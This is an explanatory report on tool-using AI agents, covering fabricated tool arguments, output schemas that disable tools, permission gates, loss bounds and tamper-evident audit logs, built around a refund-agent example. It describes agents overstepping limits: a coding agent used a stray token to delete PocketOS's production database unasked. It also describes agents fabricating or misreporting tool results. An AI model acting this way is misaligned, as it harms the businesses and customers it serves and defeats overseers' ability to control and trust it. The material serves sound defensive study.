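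Gurram then had three language models judge the same answers by majority vote. The judges had a task description as their reference, such as "Weather analysis for Mumbai", but not the correct tool results, so they could not tell whether a temperature was right. They marked 67.2% of the clean answers wrong and 69.7% of the injected ones, an increase of only 2.5 points with a confidence interval that included zero. The injections even appeared to reduce errors by 3.2 points under a crude text match, because an answer about the wrong city still shares words with the reference. These results count against judges that see only the answer and a task description, but not against judges that can see the evidence.

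Some agents reported results without running any tools. This happened in 0% of runs for GPT-4o, 38.5% for Gemini-2.0-Flash and 42.5% for Hermes-3-Llama-3.1-8B, according to a rule-based count that misses about a third of the cases flagged by model judges. The injections had almost no effect on Gemini-2.0-Flash, but it ran no tool in 165 of its 175 injected runs, so this result doesn't show robustness.

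The harness caused much of this. Its parser looked for a final answer first, so when a model wrote an action and a final answer in the same response, the run ended before the action took place. That happened in 462 of the 469 proprietary-model runs without a tool call. Qwen2.5-14B called tools in 61% of runs in this harness and in 93.5% with native function calling. The harness also hid the argument schemas from the models. When Gurram exposed them, GPT-4o-mini's accuracy on clean runs rose from 28.2% to 54.5%. The models are old by late 2026 standards (the seven in the paired experiment include GPT-3.5-Turbo and o3-mini), so these exact rates may not match those of current agents. The same kind of failure is still likely in newer models, because a valid but wrong argument produces an ordinary-looking result, with no error message to prompt a second attempt.

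### How an output schema can switch off the tools

A developer can put a schema on a tool call or on the agent's final reply. OpenAI's developer guide *Structured Outputs* recommends function calling for connecting a model to tools and a structured response format for shaping its replies to the user. Many agents need both, and on some systems the two interfere with each other.

A response can conform to a schema and still contain invented text, as Ye and Lin (2026) found in *Fidelity Is Not Enough*. They were testing models at the chipmaker Infineon for a service that extracts values from component datasheets, and they attached a JSON schema to each request to fix the format of the answers. On Anthropic's models, the schema applied only to the final turn. The server running an open Qwen model enforced the schema with a token mask from the first token, which blocked the token that begins a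 tool call. Qwen therefore could not open the datasheet, but it still filled in the required fields and invented the source text.

The standard check for such a service is fidelity, which tests whether the extracted value matches the datasheet. Qwen's values were right, so it passed without making any tool calls. The values may have come from its training data or from the prompt, since a later code review found two ways the prompt had leaked the graded answers. Ye and Lin noticed the failure only because someone read a trace of the tool calls. After they removed the schema from the request and had the model submit its result through a tool call instead, it read the datasheets.

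*Constraint Tax in Open-Weight LLMs* (Li, Zhang and Lv, 2026) reproduced the problem in six open-weight models. Every session included a tool call when tools were available without an output schema, but none did when the schema was added, even with the setting that is supposed to require a tool call. The closed model tested, GPT-5.4-mini, called its tools in both conditions. The paper traced the cause in one serving system. The Qwen models open a tool call with a special tag, but the schema allows the output to begin only with a brace, so the tag's probability is zero whatever score the model gives it. This also explains why extra training did not help.

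The replies looked usable, but one model filled a field about a buyer's background with "Simulated Web Search Results", and another wrote that it needed to search and then did not. Li and colleagues then let the model use its tools with no output schema and called it again with the schema on and the tools off. Tool use rose from 0% to 100% of sessions, though this method requires an extra model call. Each model had only five runs per condition, but the small sample matters little because the cause was traced and the results were 100% and 0%.

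In Ye and Lin's case, the output conformed to the schema throughout, and enforcing that conformance caused the failure. The same could happen to a shop that wants a JSON summary of each claim. Its agent could fill in every field without ever looking up an order.

### When the tool returns nothing usable

An agent may also call the right tool correctly and get no usable value back. *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues, 2026) tests this situation with 1,024 items. Each item required an exact value that only a tool could supply, such as an account balance, and the tool always returned something unusable. The main analysis covered the 688 items whose value was within the tool's declared purpose, and the main model was Gemini 2.5 Flash.

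With a typical deployment prompt, 14.10% of responses asserted a value that the result could not support or declined for a false reason, such as an invented policy. The rate was 10.17% with a neutral prompt and 24.67% with the standard prompt of CrewAI, a framework for building agents. Sethi and colleagues audited the prompts of nine frameworks, and none included instructions for what to do when a tool fails.

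The tool's status field made the largest difference. Under the deployment prompt, the rate was 0.0% when the tool returned an error status and 45.3% when it returned "ok" with a redacted value. In effect, the agent reported failures that the software labelled as errors, but often missed those labelled as successes. A schema that accepts any text in the value field would accept both "[REDACTED]" and a balance.

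The remedy is to add a short instruction to the prompt that tells the model to write a line before answering, giving the retrieval status as OK or FAILED, and lists the kinds of result that count as failed. This reduced the rate from 14.10% to 0.87%, improving 92 of the 688 items and worsening one. Telling the model to verify the result without naming a failure state left the rate at 6.54%. Like a "cannot tell" code on a form, the status line gives the model a permitted way to report that it has no value.

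Software can also read the line. More than 99.6% of the responses marked FAILED were honest reports, while almost half of the responses that omitted the line contained fabrications. But every item in the benchmark had an unusable result, so the benchmark did not measure how often the instruction would make an agent reject a good value. A model from the same family as the agent judged the responses, and one person checked a sample of 30 of its labels. The remedy also transferred imperfectly to CrewAI's prompt, where it reduced the rate from 28.29% to 6.09% on a held-out half of the domains.

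Searching the text for signs of fabrication is less dependable. *AgentAM* (2026) describes an agent for metal 3D printing. In baseline runs where the model called no tool, 80.4% of answers contained a fake tool call written as text, and 17.5% also contained a fake result. A filter that looks for such markup and for typical model values blocked 82% of these answers. When a different prompt told the model to disclose when no tool was available, the filter blocked only 11%, although most answers with that disclosure still gave estimated values.

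### True when read, false when acted on

Suppose the agent checks a parcel at 10:00 and the courier's system lists it as lost. At 10:02, the courier finds the parcel and delivers it. At 10:03, the agent requests a refund with the code "lost parcel". The agent didn't invent or misread anything, and the call conforms to the schema, but the reason it gives is false.

*Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies* (2026) defines this error formally for systems with several agents. One agent reads a value at time r, another writes a different value at time w, and the first commits its action at time c, where r < w < c. Ordinary programs face the same problem, but they usually act within a fraction of a second of reading. A language model may spend minutes on other steps before it acts, and waiting for human approval can extend the delay to hours.

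A gate can check for changes at the moment of the write. *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (Zheng, Long and colleagues, 2026) compares two ways to do this. A version check blocks the action if the record has changed at all since the agent read it. A predicate check retests the condition that made the action acceptable. In the paper's example, an agent plans to promote a data snapshot that it has read as validated. If an audit note then changes the record's version but leaves the snapshot eligible, only the version check blocks the promotion. If a failed validation changes the version, the promotion is unsafe and both checks block it.

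For the parcel, the predicate would be "the courier still lists this parcel as lost". This check would stop the refund after the delivery at 10:02, but not after a correction to the customer's phone number. However, a predicate check covers only the conditions that someone thought to write. If the customer wrote at 10:02 to withdraw the claim, the courier's status would be unchanged and the refund would go ahead, unless there was also a version check on the conversation.

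An agent's conclusions can remain out of date after the data behind them is refreshed. *When Agent Context Goes Stale* (2026) presents Concord, software that tracks the versions of tool results in an agent's context. According to the paper, Concord does not revise summaries, plans or decisions derived from old results. An agent that has noted "parcel lost, refund due" could therefore act on that note even after the software has updated the parcel's status.

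### Do cross-checks, lookups and provenance close the gap?

Stricter checks catch many of the false values that a loose schema lets through. Code can compare a call's fields with one another, look values up in a database and record where each value came from. The table applies these checks to the refund agent.

| Check | A false value it catches | A false value it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-field check within the call | A refund larger than the item price given in the same call | A refund and a price both taken from the lamp's order |
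| Lookup in stored data | An order number that does not exist | The lamp's order number |
| Fresh lookup just before payment | "Lost parcel" after the courier has recorded a delivery | "Lost parcel" when the courier's record is itself wrong |
| Comparison with the customer's request | The lamp's order when the message says "suitcase" | The lamp's order when the message says only "my order" |
| Provenance record | An order number that appears in no message or tool result | A real order number from the wrong record |

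Cross-field checks are the weakest, because the model writes all the fields. If it has confused the two orders, it will probably take both the price and the amount from the lamp, so the fields will agree.

A lookup compares the model's call with data the model did not write. In an example from O'Reilly, an agent offers a 50% discount to a customer whose stored limit is 15%, and a database query stops it. The same article notes that a 15% discount would pass even if the customer had asked to cancel the subscription. It proposes a separate classifier to detect the cancellation request, but says the classifier supplies evidence rather than ground truth. The more of a policy someone can write as code, the more bad decisions rules that read the database can catch.

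Comparing the call with the request best fits Gurram's injections, because the request names the city or the patient. Gurram suggests this check only as a direction for future work, because the check's success on the recorded runs was partly built into the test. An ordinary monitor for tool errors was useless here. It fired on 3.2% of injected runs and 3.5% of runs of the same tasks without an injection.

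Provenance is the record of where a value came from. *SAP* (2026), a method for generating training data, tags every argument of a tool call with its source, such as the initial state of the data or a field returned by an earlier call. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey, would also record which later steps used the tool's result. With this record, code can reject values that have no source. *EVA-Bench* (2026), a test for voice agents, treats an argument as fabricated if it cannot be traced to a user statement or an earlier tool result, even when the call works.

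The lamp's order number would pass that test, because it came from the customer's real order history. EVA-Bench also counts a value as an error if it comes from a different context and does not apply in the current one. That rule would cover this order number, but someone has to judge which context applies.

Provenance helps a judge with that work. *Judges Follow the Reference* (2026) tested four model judges on arguments whose source lay outside the part of the history they could see. When the judges also saw the step the value came from, their scores rose from between 40% and 49% to above 98%. The gains were small where the source was already visible. But a judge who follows the lamp's number back to its source will find the number there, so the judge must also ask whether it is the right source.

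A stronger design uses code instead of the model to copy values. In the Microsoft team's shift-log system, code filled the output fields that had an exact source in the input. The model filled those that needed interpretation, supplying only classifications and routing decisions, each tied to the identifier of a log entry. If the model returned a different value for a copied field, the software used the source and logged the discrepancy. When a section had nothing to report, the software recorded what it had examined, so readers could tell an uneventful shift from a fault. On synthetic logs, the share of outputs with all required content rose from 0% to 100%.

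The customer could select an order from a list before the conversation with the refund agent began, and code could then fill in the order number and limit the refund to the price paid. This would prevent the agent from confusing the lamp with the suitcase, although the customer might still click on the wrong order. The reason code could not be filled in this way, and the provenance record for it would point only to the photo, which someone would still have to judge.

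## What does permission scoping guarantee?

A permission check may also accept the lamp's order number, but it can limit what the mistake costs.

### Least privilege and the reference monitor

Permission scoping is based on the principle of least privilege. In 1975, Saltzer and Schroeder advised in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* that every program and user should have only "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". The main purpose was to limit the damage from accidents and errors, so the principle did not assume an attacker. In their airline example, a reservations clerk can change a booking if the clerk can supply the passenger's name, but only boarding staff can print a flight's passenger list.

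Least privilege concerns which permissions to grant, and something must then enforce them. Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, a report for the US Air Force, described a reference monitor, which checks every attempt by a program to use data, a device or another program against a list of authorised uses. Anderson drew the list as a matrix, with a row for each user or program, a column for each resource and the permitted operations in the cells. The mechanism has to meet three requirements:

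- Nobody can tamper with it.
- It runs on every attempt.
- It is small enough for people to analyse and test completely.

Anderson found that a Honeywell operating system of the time met none of them. For example, the hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory, but most of the operating system ran with that check suspended, even when working on a user's behalf. The operating system and its supporting software also contained 200,000 to 300,000 instructions, too many to test completely.

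The refund agent's gate can meet all three requirements if it runs outside the model, the agent cannot edit it, and the payment system accepts requests only from the gate. A second language model reviewing each call could not be a reference monitor in Anderson's sense, because nobody can test it completely.

### From a call to allow, ask or deny

A permission check is a function D(tool, arguments, state, policy) that returns allow, ask or deny. The tool and arguments come from the tool call. The state consists of stored facts, such as how much the shop has already refunded on the order. The policy is the set of rules someone wrote beforehand.

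Suppose the shop allows total refunds of up to $200 per order and 50 refunds a day, and wants a person to approve any refund above $150. The results then look like this:

| Proposed refund | Stored state | Result |
|---|---|---|
| $120 on the suitcase | Nothing refunded on the order, 12 refunds today | Allow |
| $180 on the suitcase | Nothing refunded on the order, 12 refunds today | Ask |
| $120 on the suitcase | $100 already refunded on the order | Deny |
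| $120 on the suitcase | Nothing refunded on the order, 50 refunds today | Deny |
| $120 on the lamp, by mistake | Nothing refunded on the order, 12 refunds today | Allow |

The same $120 request can succeed or fail depending on past refunds, so the gate needs its own reliable record of them instead of depending on the agent's memory.

The order of the tests also matters. *Agenra* (Shivakumar, Priya and Gao, 2026) presents a policy language for agents in which a prohibition takes precedence over a pending request, as in Mohsenzadegan and colleagues' system. If no rule covers a call, Agenra's monitor denies it, whereas Mohsenzadegan and colleagues' system sends it to a person.

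A system with what Saltzer and Schroeder call fail-safe defaults denies any action that no rule permits. If someone forgets to grant a permission, the system refuses a legitimate request and people soon notice. In a system that allows whatever no rule prohibits, a forgotten prohibition lets through an action that should be blocked, and normal use may never reveal the mistake.

### The most the refund agent can pay out

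The two limits together give an upper bound on the direct loss. Let n be the number of refunds that the gate allows in a day, and let a₁, a₂, …, aₙ be their amounts. The order cap means that no amount exceeds $200, and the daily limit means that n is at most 50. Therefore:

a₁ + a₂ + … + aₙ ≤ 50 × $200 = $10,000

This calculation does not depend on the model. The bound holds even if the agent chooses orders and amounts at random or an attacker steers it, provided the attacker cannot change or bypass the gate.

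An agent could stay within the bound for a month whether it made perfect decisions or issued 1,500 wrong refunds. The bound comes to $300,000 over a 30-day month, whereas an agent that wrongly refunds 30 worn suitcases at $120 each costs the shop $3,600. To estimate its likely loss, the shop has to measure how often the agent is wrong.

The bound also does not cover harm from refusing to act. If the agent rejects every honest claim, it makes no refund calls for the gate to check, so no spending limit can cap the losses of customers with damaged suitcases.

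The shop could reduce the bound to $4,000 by limiting refunds to 20 a day. But it receives 1,000 claims a month, or about 33 a day, so if most claims were honest, this limit would delay legitimate refunds almost every day.

The guarantee also depends on how the gate counts refunds. If the count resets at midnight, the agent could issue 50 refunds at 23:50 and 50 more at 00:10, paying out $20,000 in 20 minutes. A rolling 24-hour window prevents this. Two simultaneous requests could also each read a count of 49 and go ahead, unless the gate checks and updates the count in a single step.

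Shivakumar and colleagues count each tool call against the quota before the tool runs and do not restore the quota if the tool fails. They contrast this with Dyad, an open-source app builder that restores quota when a message fails. Counting failed attempts is safer for refunds, because a payment that seems to have timed out may have gone through.

### What the bound assumes

The $10,000 maximum depends on complete mediation, which means every route to the money passes through the gate. If the agent can also issue gift cards through a tool the gate doesn't count, the true maximum is higher. The shop may have added that tool months after someone calculated the original maximum.

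It also assumes that the agent cannot obtain stray credentials. If a developer leaves a payment key in a file the agent can read, the agent can bypass a working gate by sending a request straight to the payment provider.

The limits must be correct. If someone stores the $200 cap as 20,000 cents but the refund tool supplies amounts in dollars, the gate would allow refunds of up to $20,000 on one order. An incorrect tool description can do similar damage. In one of Shivakumar and colleagues' tests, a batch tool's registration omitted some of its effects, and the monitor allowed an undeclared deletion.

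Finally, permitted actions can be harmful in combination. The agent may be allowed to refund a suitcase and to send a replacement, but the shop doesn't want it to do both for the same claim. Policies over sequences of actions can forbid such combinations if someone anticipates them. Actions by separate copies of the agent can also add up, so if three copies each keep their own daily count, the bound becomes $30,000.

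### What Agenra proves and what it trusts

Agenra makes these assumptions unusually explicit. In its main example, an agent must reduce a confidential report to its public fields, look up Alice's address in a directory and send her the result at most once. The application installs the rules before the agent starts. A core written in Lean, a language for programs and machine-checked proofs, checks each tool call before ordinary Python code runs it.

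Every effect of a tool needs permission from two lists, one for the user and one for the application. The table lists some of the properties that Shivakumar and colleagues prove, along with the assumptions each one depends on.

| Proved | Trusted |
|---|---|
| Both lists permit each effect, and no permission exceeds its quota | Each tool has only the effects in its declaration |
| The recipient's address matches the result of the designated lookup | The directory holds the right address |
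| The message text came from the designated cleaning step | The cleaning step removes everything confidential |
| An approval existed for the exact call, and the call used it up | The reviewer judged the call correctly |

The proofs also assume that calls run one at a time and that every call passes through the monitor. The Python code that translates the policy and passes calls to Lean is outside the verified core, so an error there could undermine the result.

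An approval covers one operation on particular stored values. If the agent edits the summary afterwards, the approval no longer applies, and it doesn't cover an identical summary that the agent produces again. The core marks the approval as used before the mail tool runs, and it stays used if the message fails to send. An agent therefore can't get approval for one message and send another, or use one approval twice.

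In the case of the one-sided note, this would guarantee that the approver had approved that exact $120 refund and that the agent had used the approval only once, but the refund would still be wrong. Agenra checks that an approval exists, and how good the approver's decision is depends partly on what the agent wrote in the note.

A verified core also cannot enforce a rule that someone forgot to include in the policy. Shivakumar and colleagues' original policy required the text sent to Alice to be public, but didn't require it to come from the cleaning step. When they replayed calls recorded from agent runs, that policy allowed five whose text came from somewhere else. Adding the missing requirement blocked all five and still allowed all six legitimate orders of work. But the agent could still clean the wrong document and send the result, unless the application added another rule about the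 cleaning step's input.

Widening one permission in a correct policy can block legitimate actions and allow ones the policy used to prevent. Suppose an agent may delete A once and B once, and the monitor checks the permission for B first. Someone then widens that permission to cover either item. If the agent deletes A first, the monitor uses up the widened permission and then refuses to let the agent delete B, so a legitimate task fails. The agent can also now delete A twice, which the old policy prevented.

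Agenra includes a checker for such changes. Of 51 revisions the researchers wrote themselves, it certified all 21 that kept every declared workflow and none of the 30 that lost one. A certified revision can still be unsafe. For example, the checker accepts raising the send quota from one to two, which lets the agent send Alice the report twice.

A company can separate the model from execution without a formal proof. *Agentao* (Jin, Jiao and Tong, 2026) describes software in which the model proposes actions and the host application authorises them, and it disclaims any formal safety guarantee. Careful testing might be enough for the shop's short refund gate, but the bound would then depend on those tests.

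### The PocketOS deletion

On 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, whose software runs the daily operations of car rental firms. The company's founder, Crane, published a detailed account about 30 hours later, titled *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*.

The agent was Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. During a routine task in staging, the environment where developers test changes, it encountered a credential mismatch and tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume at Railway, PocketOS's hosting company. To do so, it looked for an API token, a string that authorises requests, and found one in a file unrelated to the task. PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web domains, but it could also be used to delete production volumes.

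One request deleted the database in nine seconds, and the backups stored with it appeared to be gone too. The next morning, customers arrived to collect rental cars, and the rental firms had no record of these customers. Crane restored a three-month-old backup and helped customers reconstruct bookings from payments, calendars and emails. Railway later recovered all the data, according to its own account (Abdelwahab, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*).

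Scoping failed because the agent could access a token with wide powers. Railway's API checked the token, and the token authorised the deletion. The check worked, but it enforced a much broader permission than PocketOS had meant to give.

The agent showed poor judgment by choosing to delete storage when nobody had asked it to, without finding out what it was deleting. *How to manage AI agents without wrecking your business* (Aquino, 2026) reports, from an interview with Crane, that the volume had the same name in staging and production. When asked for an explanation, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. Crane calls this a confession, but the agent wrote it afterwards, and it may not describe what led to the deletion request. The request itself is much firmer evidence than the agent's explanation.

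The loss required both an overpowered token and a bad decision by the agent. PocketOS would have lost only a test volume if the agent had made the same decision with no access beyond staging. If the agent had asked for help with the mismatch, the token would have stayed in its file, probably unnoticed. PocketOS had also given the agent written safety rules, but they did not stop the call.

### Which narrower scope would have prevented it?

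Crane wrote that Railway's tokens could not be limited by operation, environment or resource. Abdelwahab contradicts part of this. Railway offered tokens for a whole account, one workspace or one project, and users could restrict a project token to one environment. It also offered OAuth, which lets a user grant specific permissions to an outside application. The PocketOS token covered the whole account, and Abdelwahab concedes that Railway's token creation process did not make the right choice obvious.

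A token restricted to staging would have prevented the deletion. But PocketOS wanted this token for managing domains, probably the ones its customers used, in which case the token needed access to production. A token restricted to production could still have deleted the production volume. A project token without an environment restriction could also have deleted it if staging and production belonged to the same project.

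The best scope for this job would restrict the token by operation, so that it could change domains and do nothing else. None of the three kinds of token in Abdelwahab's list offers this. Even without such a token, PocketOS could have kept the domain token where the agent could not read it and given the agent a separate token for staging.

Abdelwahab also recommends Railway's server for AI tools, which limits what an agent can do through it to a fixed list of tools. Abdelwahab's argument that this makes it impossible for an agent to go rogue is too strong, because an agent may be able to bypass the server. The PocketOS agent used a token it had found to send its request directly to the API. Railway's server helps by storing no tokens on the user's machine, but it doesn't remove tokens already there.

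Railway has since changed its API so that deletions can be undone for 48 hours, as they already could on its dashboard. If someone notices in time, this limits the damage without narrowing the token's permissions or improving the agent's judgment. At PocketOS, Crane noticed almost immediately because customers' systems went down. A 48-hour delay on refunds would be less effective, because a wrongly refunded customer has no reason to complain.

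### How common is excess access?

*Identity and Access Gaps in the Age of Autonomous AI* (Baron, 2026) reports that 74% of organisations in a Cloud Security Alliance survey agreed that agents often receive more access than they need. The survey covered 228 IT and security professionals in January 2026 (Help Net Security, *Who owns AI agent access?*, 2026). Of those surveyed, 43% said their agents used shared service accounts, and 31% said agents operated under a human user's identity. An agent that borrows an account in either way has no row of its own in Anderson's matrix, so it receives every permission attached to that account.

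An organization's confidence that its agents have only the access they need is a poor guide to the controls it has in place. *Survey finds AI access controls lag behind confidence* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports on a survey of 202 IT and security leaders. Of these, 94% were confident that their agents had no more access than necessary, but only 33% provisioned agents with least privilege, so at least 61% were confident without doing so. Only 34% checked an agent's authority when it tried to act.

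The Cloud Security Alliance's *More Than Half of Organizations Experience AI Agent Scope Violations* (2026) reports a third survey, with 445 responses, in which 53% of organisations had seen agents exceed their intended permissions. Some of these cases may be similar to the one at PocketOS, where the agent exceeded what the company intended but stayed within what the token allowed.

Vendors of security products for AI agents backed all three surveys, and respondents were reporting on their own organisations, so the exact percentages may not be accurate. Still, the excess has a plausible cause. In Baron's survey, 43% said that setting up and maintaining authentication for a typical agent takes one to ten days of work. Reusing an existing account is much quicker. Saltzer and Schroeder anticipated this problem when they advised designers to make protection easy enough that people routinely use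 it correctly.

### Do tight scopes waste the model's flexibility?

One objection to narrow permissions is that they defeat the purpose of using a model, since someone must again predict which actions the agent will need. This objection is serious for a coding agent, which can't fix a bug if the cause turns out to be in a file it isn't allowed to edit.

This problem is less serious for the refund agent, whose limits restrict the size and number of payments but not the reasons for them. The agent can still interpret an unusual message or an unclear photo. The limits block the right action only when it falls outside them, such as a $350 refund for an expensive suitcase. The shop can have the gate send those cases to a person instead of denying them.

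Tests of agents with and without such controls are mostly encouraging. Shivakumar and colleagues compared Agenra with a simpler guard and with no guard. Three configurations of Claude models completed every banking task in all three conditions. On GitHub tasks, Claude Sonnet 5.5 at medium effort completed 27 of 27 in each condition, and the weaker Haiku 5.5 completed 18 of 27 in each. The guards therefore had no visible effect on how many tasks the agents completed, but the researchers knew the tasks when they wrote the policies.

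Writing one policy for many tasks is harder. *Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026) does this for coding agents that can run any shell command. Its software runs each command in a disposable copy of the file system, observes the effects and keeps them only if the policy allows them. Among runs whose actions the software could trace, it wrongly blocked 2.3% of harmless runs on one benchmark and 5.0% on another. These mistaken blocks are a nuisance, but they leave most of the agent's flexibility intact.

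Use limits can also block legitimate work. Suppose the shop grants two single-use permissions for a claim, one for a refund or a replacement and the other for a refund or store credit. When the agent issues a refund, the gate must count it against one of the two. Using the first prevents the agent from sending a replacement later, and using the second prevents it from giving store credit, though either action would have been possible if the gate had used the other permission for the refund. Shivakumar and colleagues give a machine-checked proof that no fixed method of choosing between such overlapping permissions avoids this, unless it can predict later calls or reassign earlier ones. The shop could avoid the conflict by granting a separate permission for each action, but it would then lose the limit of two actions per claim.

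Starting with narrow limits still makes sense, because staff can see the refusals and widen the limits where necessary. Before each change, the shop can calculate how much more it could lose. If it raises the order cap to $400 so that the agent can handle expensive luggage alone, the shop's maximum daily loss rises to $20,000.

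## What do audit logs guarantee?

Unless software records the calls, staff can't see which refunds the gate blocked or how often the agent refunded worn suitcases. A company that says it logs everything its agent does may be claiming any of five properties.

| Property | What an auditor can establish from the log |
|---|---|
| Integrity | Nobody has altered or removed an entry since the software wrote it |
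| Completeness | Every action has an entry |
| Attribution | Which agent or person took or approved each action |
| Reconstruction | What happened, step by step |
| Explanation | Why the agent did it |

Cryptography can protect a log's integrity. Whether the log is complete and attributes actions correctly depends on how the company sets up its systems, and whether events can be reconstructed depends on what the software records. No known method guarantees a true explanation of a language model's decision.

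### A chain of fingerprints

A hash function turns a record of any length into a short fingerprint, and even a small change to the record produces a different one. In a hash chain, each fingerprint covers both the new entry and the previous fingerprint. Mohsenzadegan and colleagues use one for their governance layer's audit records. If Rᵢ is the i-th record, hᵢ is its fingerprint and ‖ means joining two pieces of data, then:

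hᵢ = SHA256(hᵢ₋₁ ‖ Rᵢ)

SHA-256, a standard hash function, is too long to work through by hand, but a much cruder fingerprint shows how the chain works. Starting from 0, the shop could multiply the previous fingerprint by 7, add the refund in dollars and keep the last three digits. The last column gives the fingerprints the log would need if someone changed the lamp refund from $45 to $15.

| Entry | Calculation | Fingerprint | Fingerprint after the change |
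|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Suitcase, $120 | 7 × 0 + 120 = 120 | 120 | 120 |
| 2. Lamp, $45 | 7 × 120 + 45 = 885 | 885 | 855 |
| 3. Kettle, $30 | 7 × 885 + 30 = 6,225 | 225 | 015 |

If someone edits only the amount, an auditor who repeats the calculation gets a fingerprint of 855 where the log has 885. If they also correct that fingerprint, the kettle entry's fingerprint no longer matches. Deleting the lamp entry also breaks the chain, because the kettle's fingerprint would then have to be 870.

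But someone who can write to the whole log can recalculate every fingerprint after the change, which makes the log consistent again. Removing the kettle entry is even easier, since the two entries before it remain valid. To detect either change, the auditor needs a copy of the latest fingerprint, 225, kept outside the log. Mohsenzadegan and colleagues therefore require protecting the latest fingerprint or a checkpoint outside the log's storage, or authenticating it with a signature. A signature helps only if the person changing the log has no access to the signing key.

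The outside copy has to be kept where the agent can't access it, even if nobody expects the agent to cheat. An agent with the kind of access that PocketOS's agent had could wipe a log by mistake. The saved fingerprint would reveal the loss but wouldn't restore the entries, so the shop also needs a backup of the log.

The chain guarantees that an auditor can detect any change to the entries covered by the outside fingerprint. This assumes that the outside copy is safe and that nobody can find two records with the same fingerprint. The crude version doesn't meet the second assumption, because a $1,120 refund for the suitcase also has the fingerprint 120. Finding such a pair for SHA-256 is considered infeasible.

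*Halo-record* (Zorz, 2026) describes an existing open-source agent audit trail that a vendor runs but cannot edit, and that the vendor's customer can verify.

A hash chain protects a false entry as well as a true one. If the refund agent records "transit damage" for the worn suitcase, the chain proves only that nobody has changed the entry since. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) makes a similar distinction in an analytical case about a procurement agent. It argues that once records are tamper-evident, an auditor can mechanically detect that someone has altered the agent's list of exceptions. The auditor would have only some chance of noticing if a supplier's note had misled the agent into leaving an exception off the list.

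### A valid log with a missing entry

*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) gives a constructed example of a firm whose agent emails documents. The agent's signed, hash-chained log passes verification. It records three external emails with attachments, but the firm's mail gateway shows four from the agent's account.

Zhao proves that no check of the agent's log alone can rule this out. Suppose the shop's agent issues three approved refunds in a month and the software logs all three. In a second possible month, the agent issues the same three refunds plus an unapproved one that the software fails to log. The two logs are identical, so a rule that reads only the log must give the same verdict on both. But the claim that every refund had an approval is true only in the first month, so the only sound verdict is "undecidable". Signatures and hash chains don't help, because both logs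 would pass those checks.

The remedy is a record that neither the agent nor the team running it writes. For the shop, this could be the payment provider's statement, which lists payouts however they were requested. If the agent found a stray payment key and bypassed the refund tool, the payout would be on the statement but not in the tool's log. The shop should check the statement for payouts missing from the log, and the log for refunds missing from the statement, which may never have gone through.

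In an experiment that Zhao cites, Dai and colleagues introduced 28 omissions and fabrications into agents' records. A hash chain over the log kept by the agent's own harness flagged none of them, while a second log kept outside the harness flagged all 28.

Refuting a claim takes less evidence than supporting it. A single unapproved payout refutes the claim that a person approves every refund, provided the approval records are complete. Supporting the claim requires independent evidence that rules out any unrecorded violation. Records can also be lost by accident. In Zhao's example, a storage migration loses an hour of approval records. Zhao classes one email from that hour with no surviving approval as undecidable rather than as a violation, because the approval may have existed.

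### Who sent the fourth email?

The gateway records only the account that sent the extra email, so an auditor can't tell whether the agent sent it outside its logged path, the log dropped the entry, or a person used the same account. This could easily happen, since Baron's survey found that many agents use shared service accounts. The obvious fix is to give each agent its own credentials and record which credentials each request used.

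Approval records need the same care. In Zhao's example, the agent's chat interface recorded a confirmation for another email under an employee's account, but the separate server that issues permissions has no matching approval. The auditor can conclude that the interface recorded a confirmation, but not that the employee authorised that email. A stronger record would come from the permission server and name the exact recipient and attachment, though it still would not show what the employee understood when approving the email.

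### What must the log record?

A complete, unaltered log may still record too little about each action. Zhao discusses a September 2026 draft from the IETF, an internet standards body, that lists seven minimum fields for audit records. They include the requested action but not the arguments that determine its effect, such as an email's recipient. A refund log that met only this minimum could show that the agent had issued a refund but omit both the order number and the amount.

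Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, measured the cost of missing fields. They took recorded agent runs that other researchers had published and checked them against rules in metric first-order temporal logic, a formal language for stating what must happen before what, and how recently. For example, one rule is:

□ ∀a (destructive(a) → ◆ approved(a))

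This means that at every point (□), if an action a is destructive, someone must have approved it earlier (◆). Four more rules required earlier approval for other kinds of action, such as payments and sending data outside the organisation.

The five rules flagged 71.8% of the 483 recorded attacks in one collection, STAC, and 70.1% of the successful attacks on GPT-4o in another, AgentDojo. But they flagged 29.3% of 123 harmless AgentDojo runs too, because of missing information in the records rather than a fault in the rules' logic. None of AgentDojo's 6,899 GPT-4o runs contained an explicit approval, so rules that required one fired on every risky type of action, and a list of keywords would have given the same results. In banking tasks, where harmless work also involves moving money, the rules flagged 79.2% of harmless runs. Neither collection recorded real timestamps, so the researchers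 could not test a rule such as "consent within the last 24 hours".

One extra field reduced the payment rule's false alarms, though the rule also caught fewer attacks. When the rule used only the type of action, it flagged 79.2% of successful banking attacks and 44.0% of harmless runs. When it could also check whether the payee had appeared in earlier account data, it flagged 70.0% of the attacks and 24.0% of the harmless runs. This comparison included only 25 harmless runs, but false alarms also fell across a much larger set from other models.

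Kekatos and colleagues conclude that the value of formal monitoring depends as much on what the trace records as on what the rule language can express. They propose recording 12 fields for each event: the time, actor, tool, action, object, recipient, data source, approval, session, state before, state after, and the trust domain that the data came from. The software around the agent has all of these when it calls a tool, so recording them takes little extra work. An approval field is no use, however, if the agent never asks for approval. In τ-bench, a set of customer service tasks whose rules require confirmation before changes, the user gave explicit permission beforehand in 52.5% of 1,980 runs.

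This study concerns attacks, but the same fields would help the shop investigate the lamp refund. An auditor would need the customer's message, the order number and the lookup that supplied it. More fields would not help much with the worn suitcase, because the auditor would still have to judge the photo. Similarly, Kekatos and colleagues acknowledge that their rules cannot assess the roughly 29% of STAC cases that are harmful because of what a text means.

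### Finding the step that went wrong

A failure can be hard to diagnose even with a detailed trace. In *Diagnosing with Insights*, Bi, Gao and colleagues (2026) gave language models traces of failed runs and asked what had gone wrong. The best model used on its own, GPT-5.1, achieved 18.15% accuracy.

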